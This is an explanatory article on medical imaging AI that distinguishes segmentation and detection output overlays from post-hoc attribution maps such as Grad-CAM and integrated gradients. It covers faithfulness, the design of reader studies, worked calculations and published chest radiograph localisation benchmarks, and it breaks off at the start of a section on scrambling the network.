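# Model output overlays and post-hoc attribution maps in medical imaging

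## Two kinds of heatmap and how a study can test them

Output overlays and attribution maps are two kinds of picture that diagnostic software lays over a medical scan. An output overlay shows where the software predicts a lesion is. An attribution map is calculated after the software has reached a result for the whole image, and is meant to show which parts of the image contributed to that result. Both can appear as patches of colour running from blue to red, and people call both heatmaps, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. Attribution maps are especially common in research. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 scoping review, found visual methods such as Grad-CAM in 163 of the 305 studies that explained a cancer-imaging model after the fact.

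Suppose two patients have pneumonia at the base of the right lung, and both chest radiographs come back with a red patch there. One radiograph went to a segmentation network trained on images in which radiologists had outlined the diseased lung by hand. The network outputs a probability of disease for every pixel, and red marks the area it predicts to be pneumonia. The other radiograph went to a classifier, which output a 96% probability of bacterial pneumonia but no location. Grad-CAM produced the red patch afterwards by weighting the classifier's last feature maps (coarse grids that record which visual patterns occur where) by the gradient of the class score. This patch marks the area that raised the pneumonia score.

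The classifier's radiograph resembles a published example. *FLIFuse*, a paper on a network that tells viral from bacterial pneumonia, includes a Grad-CAM map for an image that the network correctly labelled bacterial with 95.93% confidence. The hot spots largely coincide with the consolidated lung, where fluid has replaced air, and the paper presents this as a sign that the model is interpretable. That may be right, but agreement with the lesion is the test for a segmentation network's patch, whereas a Grad-CAM patch is meant to show which parts of the image influenced the classification.

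*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier as a model that takes an image as input and outputs the probability that it belongs to a class. This is an image-level score, meaning one number for the whole image. A detector outputs a list of places, usually boxes, each with its own confidence. A segmenter labels each pixel, so its output has a shape. Developers can also reduce a detector's output to an image-level score, for instance by keeping only the highest box confidence, but the model produces locations first, and an output overlay displays them. An ordinary classifier has no location to display. Much of the appeal of attribution maps is that they seem to supply one without extra work.

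The type of network doesn't fully determine the type of picture. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) ran two attribution methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, on a detector that finds lesions in synthetic mammograms. The detector's boxes are output overlays, while the heatmaps the team computed from its inner layers are attribution maps. A single screen could show both.

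### Right about the anatomy, right about the model

An output overlay is right or wrong about the anatomy, so it is judged on localisation accuracy, which is how well it matches the place where experts say the abnormality is. A common score is intersection over union, the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. Clinicians can also check the overlay by looking at it. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* argues that doctors need not understand every step inside a deep network if they can verify its output by eye, and gives segmentation as its example, whereas a diagnosis or prognosis needs more explanation.

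An attribution map describes the model, so it is judged by its faithfulness to the model. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the method of that name, defines faithfulness as a visualisation's ability to explain accurately the function the model has learned. A radiologist's outline can't measure faithfulness. The usual test is to cover the reddest regions of the image and see whether the model's score falls.

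Selvaraju and colleagues, who developed Grad-CAM, tried a version of this on 2,510 everyday photographs. They masked patches of each image and compared the changes in score with the Grad-CAM map. The rank correlation was 0.254, compared with 0.168 to 0.220 for three other methods, so Grad-CAM did best but the agreement was still weak. They treated localisation as a different property and tested it separately, by drawing a box around the strongest Grad-CAM region and comparing it with the object's true position.

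The difference matters most when the model itself is bad. Radiographers mark left and right on an X-ray with small metal letters. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech et al., 2018) reports that these markers often appeared in a way specific to each hospital, so a network could easily identify where an image came from. In the study's data, 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A classifier trained on the pooled images can therefore raise its pneumonia score when an image contains a Mount Sinai marker, which is an example of shortcut learning.

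A perfect attribution method applied to that classifier would highlight the metal letter in the corner. The map would be useless for locating the pneumonia, but it would correctly show what the model relies on, which is probably the most useful thing anyone could learn about that model. A map that highlighted the lung would look far more convincing but would be false. Lago and colleagues give nearly the same example, with patient information in the background of the image in place of the marker.

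In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call how convincing an explanation is to people its "plausibility". Because plausibility differs from faithfulness, they argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human labels. People who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need one. The paper is about language software, but the rule also applies to medical imaging. Researchers can use a radiologist's outline to grade an output overlay, but not to grade an attribution map as an explanation.

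*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* reports an experiment that bears on whether, outside extreme cases, a map that moves onto the lesion also moves closer to what the model uses. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 classifier to sort 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients into three tumour types. Then they trained it again with an extra term that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped.

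The maps did move onto the tumours. The hottest pixel fell inside the radiologists' outline in 36.02% of images, up from 27.24%, and the share of the total heat inside the outline rose from 11.17% to 18.01%. Faithfulness did not follow in any consistent way:

- Restoring the highlighted pixels to a blanked image brought the score back somewhat better than before (0.73 rose to 0.78, where higher is better).
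- Deleting the highlighted pixels damaged the score less than before (0.36 rose to 0.41, where lower is better).
- Removing whole regions in order of heat gave 0.57 for both models.

The pituitary tumours gave the oddest result. Both models classified more than 94% of them correctly, yet the hottest pixel was inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The maps may have been poor, or the models may have been using something other than the tumour, which earlier work had shown to be possible with this dataset. Localisation scores cannot distinguish the two explanations, and Akter and colleagues leave the question open. Their experiment was small, with one dataset, one architecture and one random seed, but it shows that localisation accuracy can improve without a general improvement in faithfulness.

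Faithfulness is also harder to measure. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven attribution methods on a vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and weighs them against one another) that sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches in the order each map ranked them and recorded how fast the model's confidence fell, where a faster fall gave a lower score. When they blacked the patches out, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, which is practically no difference. When they instead removed the patches from the network's computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512.

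The maps and the model were the same both times, and only the eraser changed. Their likely explanation is that a scan with black holes in it resembles nothing the model met in training, so its confidence drops whatever the holes cover. They consider removal from the computation the more principled test, which seems right, but a single faithfulness figure means little until one knows how the researchers did the erasing. (The classifier was also a mediocre one, with 57% accuracy on 116 test scans.)

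### Names are a poor guide

Two papers on tuberculosis show how little readers can rely on a heatmap's label. In *Detecting Disease in Radiographs with Intuitive Confidence*, Jaeger (2015) slides a known abnormal patch of lung across a new chest radiograph. At each position, the program compares the two using histograms of brightness, texture and shape, without a deep network, and uses their similarity as its confidence that the spot is abnormal. Jaeger colours the confidence values and calls the result a "saliency map", in which red marks regions that the program is very confident are abnormal. The map is an output overlay, because the program gives no earlier verdict on the whole image for it to explain. If a red region is healthy lung, the program has made a mistake.

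In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, Lee, Fox and colleagues (2024), working for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, trained EfficientNet classifiers on 152,012 chest radiographs of people applying to enter the United States. The classifiers output image-level scores. The team then produced attribution maps for a small selection of images, using Grad-CAM and XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image. They explored these maps as "approximate abnormality localization", a purpose that overlays serve.

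Lee and colleagues had no expert boxes to compare the maps with, and they reasonably call the step exploratory. But their results describe the two methods as identifying similar regions "as being abnormal", which a calculation about a classifier's score cannot establish. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) object to this use in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They point out that saliency maps were never meant for detection or segmentation, but clinical researchers use them for these tasks anyway.

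A paper can shift from one meaning to the other within a few lines. *A deep learning model using chest X-ray for identifying TB and NTM-LD* explains in a caption that hotter colours mark areas more important to the network's final decision, which precisely describes an attribution map, but the accompanying text says that the network correctly localised the lesions. *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology* gives "attention-maps, heatmaps, or sensitivity maps" as other names for saliency maps, and also counts heatmaps from image segmentation as explainability. The names of the two standards vary too. Lago and colleagues use "plausibility" for agreement with expert ground truth and "fidelity" for faithfulness.

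The source of the number behind each colour is a better guide than any of these words. The picture is an output overlay if the model outputs that number as its answer for that spot, and an attribution map if someone calculated the number afterwards from a score for the whole image. A few network designs are hard to classify this way.

### What a reader study can isolate

Researchers use a reader study to test whether a heatmap helps clinicians, because localisation accuracy and faithfulness do not measure this. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions, and the researchers check their answers against a reference diagnosis.

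Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or a model calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that they call healthy. Both depend on the threshold for calling a case diseased. At one threshold, Lee and colleagues' tuberculosis classifier had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 93% on their own test images. Jaeger notes that counting only the dark red regions as abnormal would reduce false alarms. However, a stricter threshold usually misses more disease. The area under the curve, or AUC, covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

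The conditions in a reader study are its arms. In the unaided arm readers see the image with no AI help. In the prediction-only arm they also see the model's score or label. In the prediction-plus-map arm they see the same score and an attribution map as well. Imagine (the numbers are invented) that readers catch 70 of 100 fractures unaided, 80 with the score, and 81 with the score and the map. A study without the prediction-only arm would report eleven extra fractures for readers who had "AI heatmaps", and most people would credit the heatmaps. The score did nearly all the work. In general:

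(prediction plus map − unaided) = (prediction only − unaided) + (prediction plus map − prediction only)

Only the last bracket isolates the effect of the map. Comparing unaided reading with full AI help measures the combined effect of the score, the map, and any extra attention readers give an image because they have a computer's answer to check. That comparison gives no separate estimate for the map, though a hospital deciding whether to buy the software may care about little besides the combined effect.

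Lago and colleagues suggest that users could do the task with and without the explanation, which is sound advice if the prediction stays on the screen both times. It also helps to report results separately for cases where the model was wrong. A map could help the reader notice the error in those cases, and an average over mostly correct predictions can hide a benefit or a harm.

The same readers often see the same images in every arm. This removes differences in skill from the comparison but lets readers remember cases, so researchers leave a washout period, a gap between sessions long enough for memories to fade. If readers instead look at an image unaided and then immediately again with AI, part of any improvement may come from the second look.

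The study arms need rethinking for an output overlay, because the overlay is the prediction. Removing a detector's boxes leaves either nothing or an image-level score that the developers derived from the boxes. Comparing that score with the full overlay is a valid experiment, but it measures the value of knowing where the lesion is, not the value of an explanation.

Even if the prediction-plus-map arm clearly performed better, that would be evidence that the map is useful, not that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users find the sensible-looking highlights more convincing and so perform better, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answer.

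This matters in medicine because researchers use these maps to help people judge a model's output. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 reader study in radiography, pairs an abnormality score for X-rays of the shoulder, arm and hand with a saliency map, so that participants can judge whether the score comes from the appropriate part of the image. If the map is faithful, a radiographer who sees red on the wrong bone has good reason to discard the score. If it isn't, she may be discarding a correct prediction because of a fault in the map.

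## How each map is computed, and the models for which the two coincide

How the software computes a map determines whether the map can have faults that the prediction doesn't. An output overlay can't, because it is the prediction. The network calculates a value for every location, and the software colours the locations whose values are above a threshold.

### From an expert's outline to a coloured patch

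Many segmentation tools use a U-Net, the design that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox introduced in *U-Net* (2015). One half of the network shrinks the image in steps to gather context, and the other half enlarges the result so that the network can place boundaries precisely. As *U-Net and its variants for Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) explains, the network also copies feature maps from the first half to the second, and a final softmax layer classifies every pixel. For a pixel with a raw score of a for lesion and b for background, softmax gives the probability of lesion as

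p = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

During training, a loss function compares these probabilities with a mask drawn by experts. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a pixel with probability p adds −log p to the total if it lies inside the experts' outline and −log(1 − p) if it lies outside. A lesion pixel therefore adds 0.11 if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. A patch in the wrong part of the lung raises the loss both for the healthy pixels it covers and for the diseased pixels it misses. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, so a segmenter learns directly where lesions are.

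The software then colours the pixels whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2026) trained a 3D U-Net and two other networks to outline lesions on brain MRI. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 and chose 0.3, which gave the best match to the experts' masks on their validation scans. A voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) with a 35% probability of being lesion therefore counts as lesion, even though it is more likely to be healthy. The program groups neighbouring lesion voxels into individual lesions and discards any smaller than 5 cubic millimetres.

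On the test scans, the U-Net drew 3,050 outlines that overlapped an expert's and 1,818 that did not, and it missed 789 lesions. Unless the experts overlooked a lesion, each of the 1,818 is a mistake and cannot be defended as a true account of how the model works.

A detector such as RetinaNet, which *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced, is trained on boxes instead of outlines. It starts with a dense set of candidate boxes across the image. For each one it outputs a class probability and four numbers that shift and resize the box to fit the object, and the display shows the boxes whose probability exceeds a threshold. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, how many boxes are correct and how many objects they find. On everyday photographs, one RetinaNet had an average precision of 59.1% when a correct box needed an overlap with the true box (intersection over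 union) of at least 0.5, and 42.3% when it needed at least 0.75. A box can therefore locate a lesion without marking its edges accurately.

### From the score back to the pixels

An ordinary classifier learns from one label per image, and its loss does not depend on whether the evidence for pneumonia is in the lung or in the corner of the film. Attribution methods work backwards from the trained network's score.

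The simplest one uses the plain gradient, as in the saliency maps of *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Write F(x) for the class score of image x, and xᵢ for the brightness of pixel i. The map's value at that pixel is

Sᵢ(x) = ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. It is positive if brightening the pixel would raise the score and negative if brightening would lower it.

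Sensitivity is different from contribution, though. If a score equals a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 above that, the gradient at a brightness of 0.8 is zero, even though the whole score comes from that pixel.

Plain gradient maps also tend to look like static. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces this by adding random noise to N copies of the image and averaging the N maps:

Mᵢ(x) = (1/N) Σₙ Sᵢ(x + εₙ)

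Here εₙ is the noise in copy n, drawn from a normal distribution. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives its usual standard deviation as 10–20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest pixels. The resulting map is easier to read, but *SmoothGrad* describes a gain in visual coherence, which doesn't necessarily make the map more faithful. In the example above, most of the noisy copies would still land on the flat part of the curve and contribute a gradient of zero.

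Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), does solve that problem. It fades the image in from a baseline x′, often a completely black picture, and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The variable t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first five-eighths of the fade and 0 after that, so the pixel's attribution is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, the whole score. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

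The choice of baseline matters because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets exactly zero attribution. Air is dark on a chest radiograph. With a black baseline, the darkest pixels of a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around the lung) therefore get almost no attribution, even if the classifier relied on them.

Completeness also allows more than one map. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that it holds for any path from the baseline to the image, not only the straight fade in the formula. Different paths can give different maps that add up to the same total.

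Grad-CAM stops partway back, at the network's last feature maps. Let Aₖ(u,v) be the value of feature map k, also called a channel, at grid cell (u,v). Let Z be the number of cells and y the class score before the softmax. Each channel gets a weight, which is its average gradient over all the cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(u,v)

The map is the weighted sum of the channels:

L(u,v) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u,v) )

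The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues used it because they wanted the maps to show only regions that raise the score, and they argued that negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, the maps' localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Removing negative regions makes sense for a photograph of a cat beside a dog, but on a scan, a doctor may want to know about a region that counts against the disease.

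### A classifier with four cells

This example uses a classifier small enough to work out by hand. Its last layer has two channels, each a two-by-two grid of cells. The network's head, which turns feature maps into a score, averages each channel over its four cells (global average pooling) and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Channel A₁ has a weight of 1, channel A₂ has a weight of −0.5, and the bias, a constant added at the end, is zero. Both channels average 1, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

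Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map for networks with this kind of head. It skips the averaging and takes the weighted sum inside each cell, where wₖ is the weight of channel k:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v)

| Cell | A₁ | A₂ | Class activation map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
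| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The class activation map sums to 2, which is the score multiplied by the number of cells. For Grad-CAM, the gradient is 0.25 in every cell of A₁ and −0.125 in every cell of A₂. The weighted sum is therefore 1 in the top left cell and −0.25 in each of the bottom cells. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which removes the evidence against the class from the map.

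A doctor would see one red square in the top left. If the second weight were −1.5, the score would be −0.5 and the probability would drop from 62% to 38%, but she would see the same square because Grad-CAM removes the only part of the map that would change.

Software usually rescales the map as well, so that its highest value is always 1. To turn maps into boxes, Zhou and colleagues kept the areas above 20% of each map's maximum. This rule produces a box for any map with a positive cell, however low the score. By contrast, a U-Net with a fixed threshold of 0.3 can leave a healthy scan unmarked.

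### Why the map is not a second opinion

The sum in the example is no accident. On a grid of H × W cells, a network with global average pooling calculates its score z from the weights wₖ and the bias b:

z = Σₖ wₖ × (1/HW) Σ Aₖ(u,v) + b

The sum without a subscript runs over all the cells. Subtract b, multiply by HW, and add up the channels before the cells:

HW × (z − b) = Σ ( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v) ) = Σ M(u,v)

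Zhou and colleagues derived this with a sum instead of an average and with the bias set to zero, so the values in their map add up to the score itself. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) restate it in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* for a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network they trained to find 14 abnormalities. Every gradient in channel k equals wₖ/HW, so Grad-CAM is the class activation map with its negative values set to zero and the rest divided by HW. On the eight radiographs they checked, the two calculations agreed to within 0.000016 on maps that peaked at 31.25.

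The map has been called a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence that the score already summarises. Suppose a screen shows a 96% probability of pneumonia and a red patch at the base of the lung. Both come from the same products of weights and features, which the map shows on a grid before the network adds them up to produce the score. The patch therefore doesn't confirm the score independently, as a second radiologist's opinion could, although it is natural to read it that way. If mistaken evidence pushes the score to 96%, the same evidence produces the patch.

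The identity fixes only the total evidence, not its location. The same score could come from evidence in the lung or on a metal letter in the corner of the image, and the map shows which. This could in principle help someone catch an error, although Chapagai and colleagues found that the location added almost nothing beyond the model's own confidence.

The map also shows location only roughly. Chapagai and colleagues resized each radiograph to 320 × 320 pixels, and the last layer of their DenseNet has 10 × 10 cells, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. If the radiograph covers about 40 cm of the patient from side to side, a cell is about 4 cm wide, which is larger than the 3 cm limit for what radiologists call a nodule. The smooth contours on the screen come from interpolation between cells and contain no finer detail.

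Each cell also depends on more of the image than the square beneath it, because every convolution mixes in neighbouring values. So the two maps match exactly on the grid, but this doesn't show which pixels produced each value. Developers can make the grid finer by removing late layers, as Zhou and colleagues did to take one network from 7 × 7 cells to 14 × 14. A U-Net already outputs a value for each pixel.

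### When averaging the gradients goes wrong

With global average pooling, all the gradients within a channel are equal, so Grad-CAM discards no information by averaging them. Other heads give each cell its own weight. Suppose a channel has the value 2 in both top cells and 0 in both bottom cells, and the head's weights are 4 for the top left and 0 everywhere else. The score is 8, and all of it comes from the top left. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 1 and gives both top cells a value of 2, so they are equally red even though the network multiplied the top right cell by zero. If the top right cell's weight were −2, that cell would lower the score, and the two cells would still be equally red.

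Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed multiplying each cell by its own gradient before adding up the channels:

H(u,v) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(u,v) × Aₖ(u,v)

In the example, HiResCAM gives 8 and 0 for the top cells, or 8 and −4 with the negative weight. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly the locations that contribute to the score if the network ends in a single fully connected layer (one that gives every input its own weight) and the method uses the last convolutional layer. The proof works because the map's values are the terms that the network adds up to get the score, so a HiResCAM map is no more independent of the score than a class activation map is.

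Draelos and Carin illustrate the danger with a chest CT classifier and two lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM, for the same model and scans, highlighted the body wall and the heart. Here Grad-CAM made the model look worse than it was. Draelos and Carin chose these two examples and don't say how often this happens.

This error can also make the Grad-CAM map look better. Draelos and Carin asked 42 crowd workers to compare the two methods on everyday photographs, and for most kinds of object the workers more often chose the Grad-CAM map as the one focused on the object. Draelos and Carin think averaging spreads the heat beyond what the model used, and in a photograph of a large object the extra heat often lands on the object.

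Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer matches HiResCAM, apart from scale, in networks that end in global average pooling, such as ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet. Many medical classifiers use these designs. Neither method has a guarantee for networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, on which Selvaraju and colleagues ran much of their original evaluation. The match also fails for the vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues tested, which computes its score from a separate summary vector instead of averaging over the patches.

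### Designs in between

Developers can use location information to train a classifier. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021), the source of the CT classifier in the last example, combined automatic organ outlines with labels for each abnormality's location. This produced an "allowed region" for each abnormality without any drawing by hand, and training then penalised attribution outside it. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (Garret, Vacavant and Frindel, 2025) mentions a related classifier whose loss function pushes attribution on healthy tissue below zero.

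The result is still an attribution map, since it describes the evidence behind a score for the whole image. But if the heat falls in the correct organ, that is partly because the developers trained the model to put it there, so its location is weaker evidence of what the classifier would have learned from the labels alone. An allowed region can also be as large as a lung, so heat in the same lung as the nodule but 10 cm away from it would incur no penalty. Lesion outlines would set a stricter target, and the more closely training rewards an exact outline, the more the map resembles a segmenter's output.

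Another approach is to build the score out of local scores. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, cut each chest radiograph into 64 square patches and run the same network on every patch separately. If zᵢ is the raw score of patch i, the score for the image is the average,

z = (1/64) Σᵢ zᵢ

and a sigmoid function converts z into a probability. The display colours patches with positive scores red and patches with negative scores blue, so the evidence against the disease stays visible. Unlike a cell in an ordinary network's last layer, a patch score depends on nothing outside its own 64 × 64 pixels. No one has to calculate an explanation afterwards.

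This reduced accuracy only slightly, with pneumonia the main exception. Across 14 findings the AUC was 0.902, compared with 0.911 for the same type of network applied to the whole image. Wienholt and colleagues give pulmonary congestion as an example of the design's limitations, because a reader has to combine an enlarged heart with changes in both lungs to recognise it. A bias that affects the whole image, such as one manufacturer's contrast settings, would also be hard to spot because it would colour all the patches much alike.

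The model outputs a number for each patch, so the patch map looks like an output overlay. But Wienholt and colleagues trained the model only on labels for whole images, so a red patch raises the image's score but does not necessarily contain the lesion. A patch containing a hospital's metal marker could also turn red. On one radiograph that the model wrongly labelled as pneumothorax, the map traced the patient's chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition.

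Attribution methods also work on segmenters. Garret and colleagues note that people often consider this redundant, because a segmentation already shows a location. Yet the outline shows where the lesion is, while an attribution map for the outline shows which parts of the scan led the network to draw it. Spagnolo and colleagues adapted SmoothGrad to do this for one lesion at a time. For a lesion Ω that contains |Ω| voxels, the map's value at voxel v is

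M(v) = (1/(N|Ω|)) Σₙ Σ ∂y(xₙ)(v′)/∂xₙ(v)

where xₙ is one of N = 50 noisy copies of the scan, y(xₙ)(v′) is the network's raw output at voxel v′, and the inner sum runs over the voxels v′ in the lesion. Large lesions came out too faint, because voxels at opposite ends of a lesion barely affect each other. For their analysis they therefore replaced the average over the lesion with the single strongest gradient, keeping its sign.

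The maps showed that the U-Net relied more on FLAIR, a type of MRI on which these lesions are bright, than on another type, MPRAGE. This agrees with clinical practice, and an outline of the lesions could not have shown it. The researchers also blanked out everything except the lesion and gradually restored the surrounding tissue. The U-Net needed 7 mm of this tissue to find all 191 lesions in the test, all of which it had found on the intact scans. A transformer-based network needed 13 mm for its own set of lesions. Healthy tissue next to a lesion can therefore belong on the attribution map, though it would be an error on the overlay. The exact distances deserve some caution because a lesion surrounded by nothing is as unlike a real scan as the blacked-out breast MRI patches that Poolpol and colleagues warned about, and this may explain part of the effect.

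Garret and colleagues found a much narrower focus in U-Nets that outline blood vessels. They computed plain gradients for single points on the vessels, such as forks and endings. The positive attribution formed a compact blob near the point in 99.7% of 2,612 maps from liver CT and 94.6% of 8,529 maps from brain MRI. They conclude that the networks recognise vessels by local appearance and make little use of how the vessels connect, which a correct outline would not reveal. However, they looked only at points the network had labelled correctly, and a plain gradient can miss dependence on distant structures for the same reason it missed the bright pixel on the flat curve.

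### Sorting a display

Three questions are enough to sort most displays:

- Did the developers train the map against locations?
- Does the score depend on the map?
- Can the map be wrong about the anatomy and still be correct, because it is true to the model?

| Display | Trained against locations? | Score depends on it? | Wrong about anatomy but still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net outline or RetinaNet box | Yes | Yes, if the software derives a score from it | No |
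| Grad-CAM on an ordinary classifier | No | No | Yes |
| Full class activation map with global average pooling | No | Yes, its average plus the bias is the score | Yes |
| MedicalPatchNet patch scores | No | Yes, their average is the score | Yes |
| Attribution map trained towards allowed regions | Partly | Depends on the method and the head | Yes |
| Gradient map for one segmented lesion | No | No | Yes |

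The last column determines whether a display is an output overlay or an attribution map. The middle column shows where one display does both jobs. For example, if a detector's image-level score is its highest box confidence, the top box is both the model's prediction of the lesion's location and the source of the score. The box still counts as an output overlay because a box on healthy tissue is an error even if it fully explains the score.

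Some networks have one branch that classifies the image and another that outlines lesions, and the two share only their early layers. The outline is an output overlay, but the classification score isn't computed from it. A doctor who sees "96%" beside an outline of the lower lung will probably take the outline as the reason for the score, but the score could still come from the metal letter that marks left or right in the corner of the X-ray.

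## Saliency maps scored against networks trained to localise

Researchers seldom run the same test on attribution maps and output overlays using the same images. Arun and colleagues did so in a 2020 preprint, later published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. They made eight kinds of attribution map for classifiers trained only on image-level labels. They also trained two other networks on experts' outlines and boxes, then scored the attribution maps and these networks' outputs against the experts' marks.

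### Both kinds of picture on the same radiographs

The SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax Segmentation dataset supplied 10,675 chest radiographs, on which experts had outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel. The RSNA Pneumonia Detection dataset supplied 14,863, with boxes around the pneumonia. The team set aside about a tenth of each for testing, including 246 images with a pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia.

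The classifiers were the convolutional networks InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. Five of the eight attribution methods appeared earlier: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and XRAI. Smooth integrated gradients averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation computes a plain gradient but sets negative values to zero as it passes back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map.

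The output overlays came from a U-Net trained on the pneumothorax outlines and a RetinaNet trained on the pneumonia boxes. To make RetinaNet's boxes comparable with a heatmap, the team gave each pixel the probability of the highest-scoring box that covered it.

They also included a much cruder baseline, the average mask. They averaged the experts' outlines (or boxes) from the training and validation images into one picture and used it for every patient. This picture shows where the disease usually is but contains no information about the individual patient.

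The score is calculated pixel by pixel. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the experts' outline, and recall is the share of the outline's pixels that the map marks. Lowering the threshold at which a pixel counts as marked raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, and a perfect map scores 1. A map of random values scores roughly the fraction of the image that the lesion fills, so about 0.02 for a lesion that fills 2%.

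| Picture | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution map (smooth integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best attribution map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localise | 0.404 (U-Net) | 0.596 (RetinaNet) |

The trained localisers beat every attribution map on both datasets. Scores are higher throughout for pneumonia, partly because its target is a box, which is bigger and simpler than the outlined edge of a collapsed lung.

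The localisers outperformed the saliency maps even though they were only slightly better at recognising the disease. When the team reduced the U-Net's output to an image-level score, its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.893, compared with 0.889 for InceptionV3, yet the U-Net's output located the pneumothorax far better than InceptionV3's saliency maps did. For pneumonia, RetinaNet reached an AUC of 0.949 and InceptionV3 0.936.

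### Why the average mask is hard to beat

On pneumothorax, only XRAI clearly beat the average mask. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM did about as well as the mask, and the other four methods did worse. On pneumonia, the average mask beat every method except XRAI.

This reflects poorly on the maps, but the average mask contains the positions and typical sizes of more than 2,000 outlined pneumothoraces, or of the pneumonia boxes on more than 5,000 radiographs. The classifiers were given none of these annotations. Lungs also sit in much the same place on most chest radiographs, so a mask that marks the usual locations gets many pixels right for a new patient.

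Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes its highlighted area extend past the edge of a thin pneumothorax, which lowers its score. Gradient maps are speckled, so every dark pixel between two bright ones inside the lesion counts as a miss.

Qiu (2026), in the preprint *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much a map's position contributes to its localisation score. For each finding, the box drawn from a classifier's map was kept the same size and moved to a shifted, random or central position. If the moved boxes score as well as the original, the map's position has added nothing. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM beat the best of these controls on only two to four of seven findings in one dataset and two of eight in another. Three radiologists beat it on four to seven findings.

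The problem is clearest for an enlarged heart, where a box in a fixed place scored a perfect 1.0 because the heart is always in the middle of the chest. Leaving that finding out cut the average localisation accuracy of class activation maps from 0.49 to 0.42. Many papers report such averages with no positional control, and some of the accuracy they report comes from the predictable position of anatomy.

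### Scrambling the network

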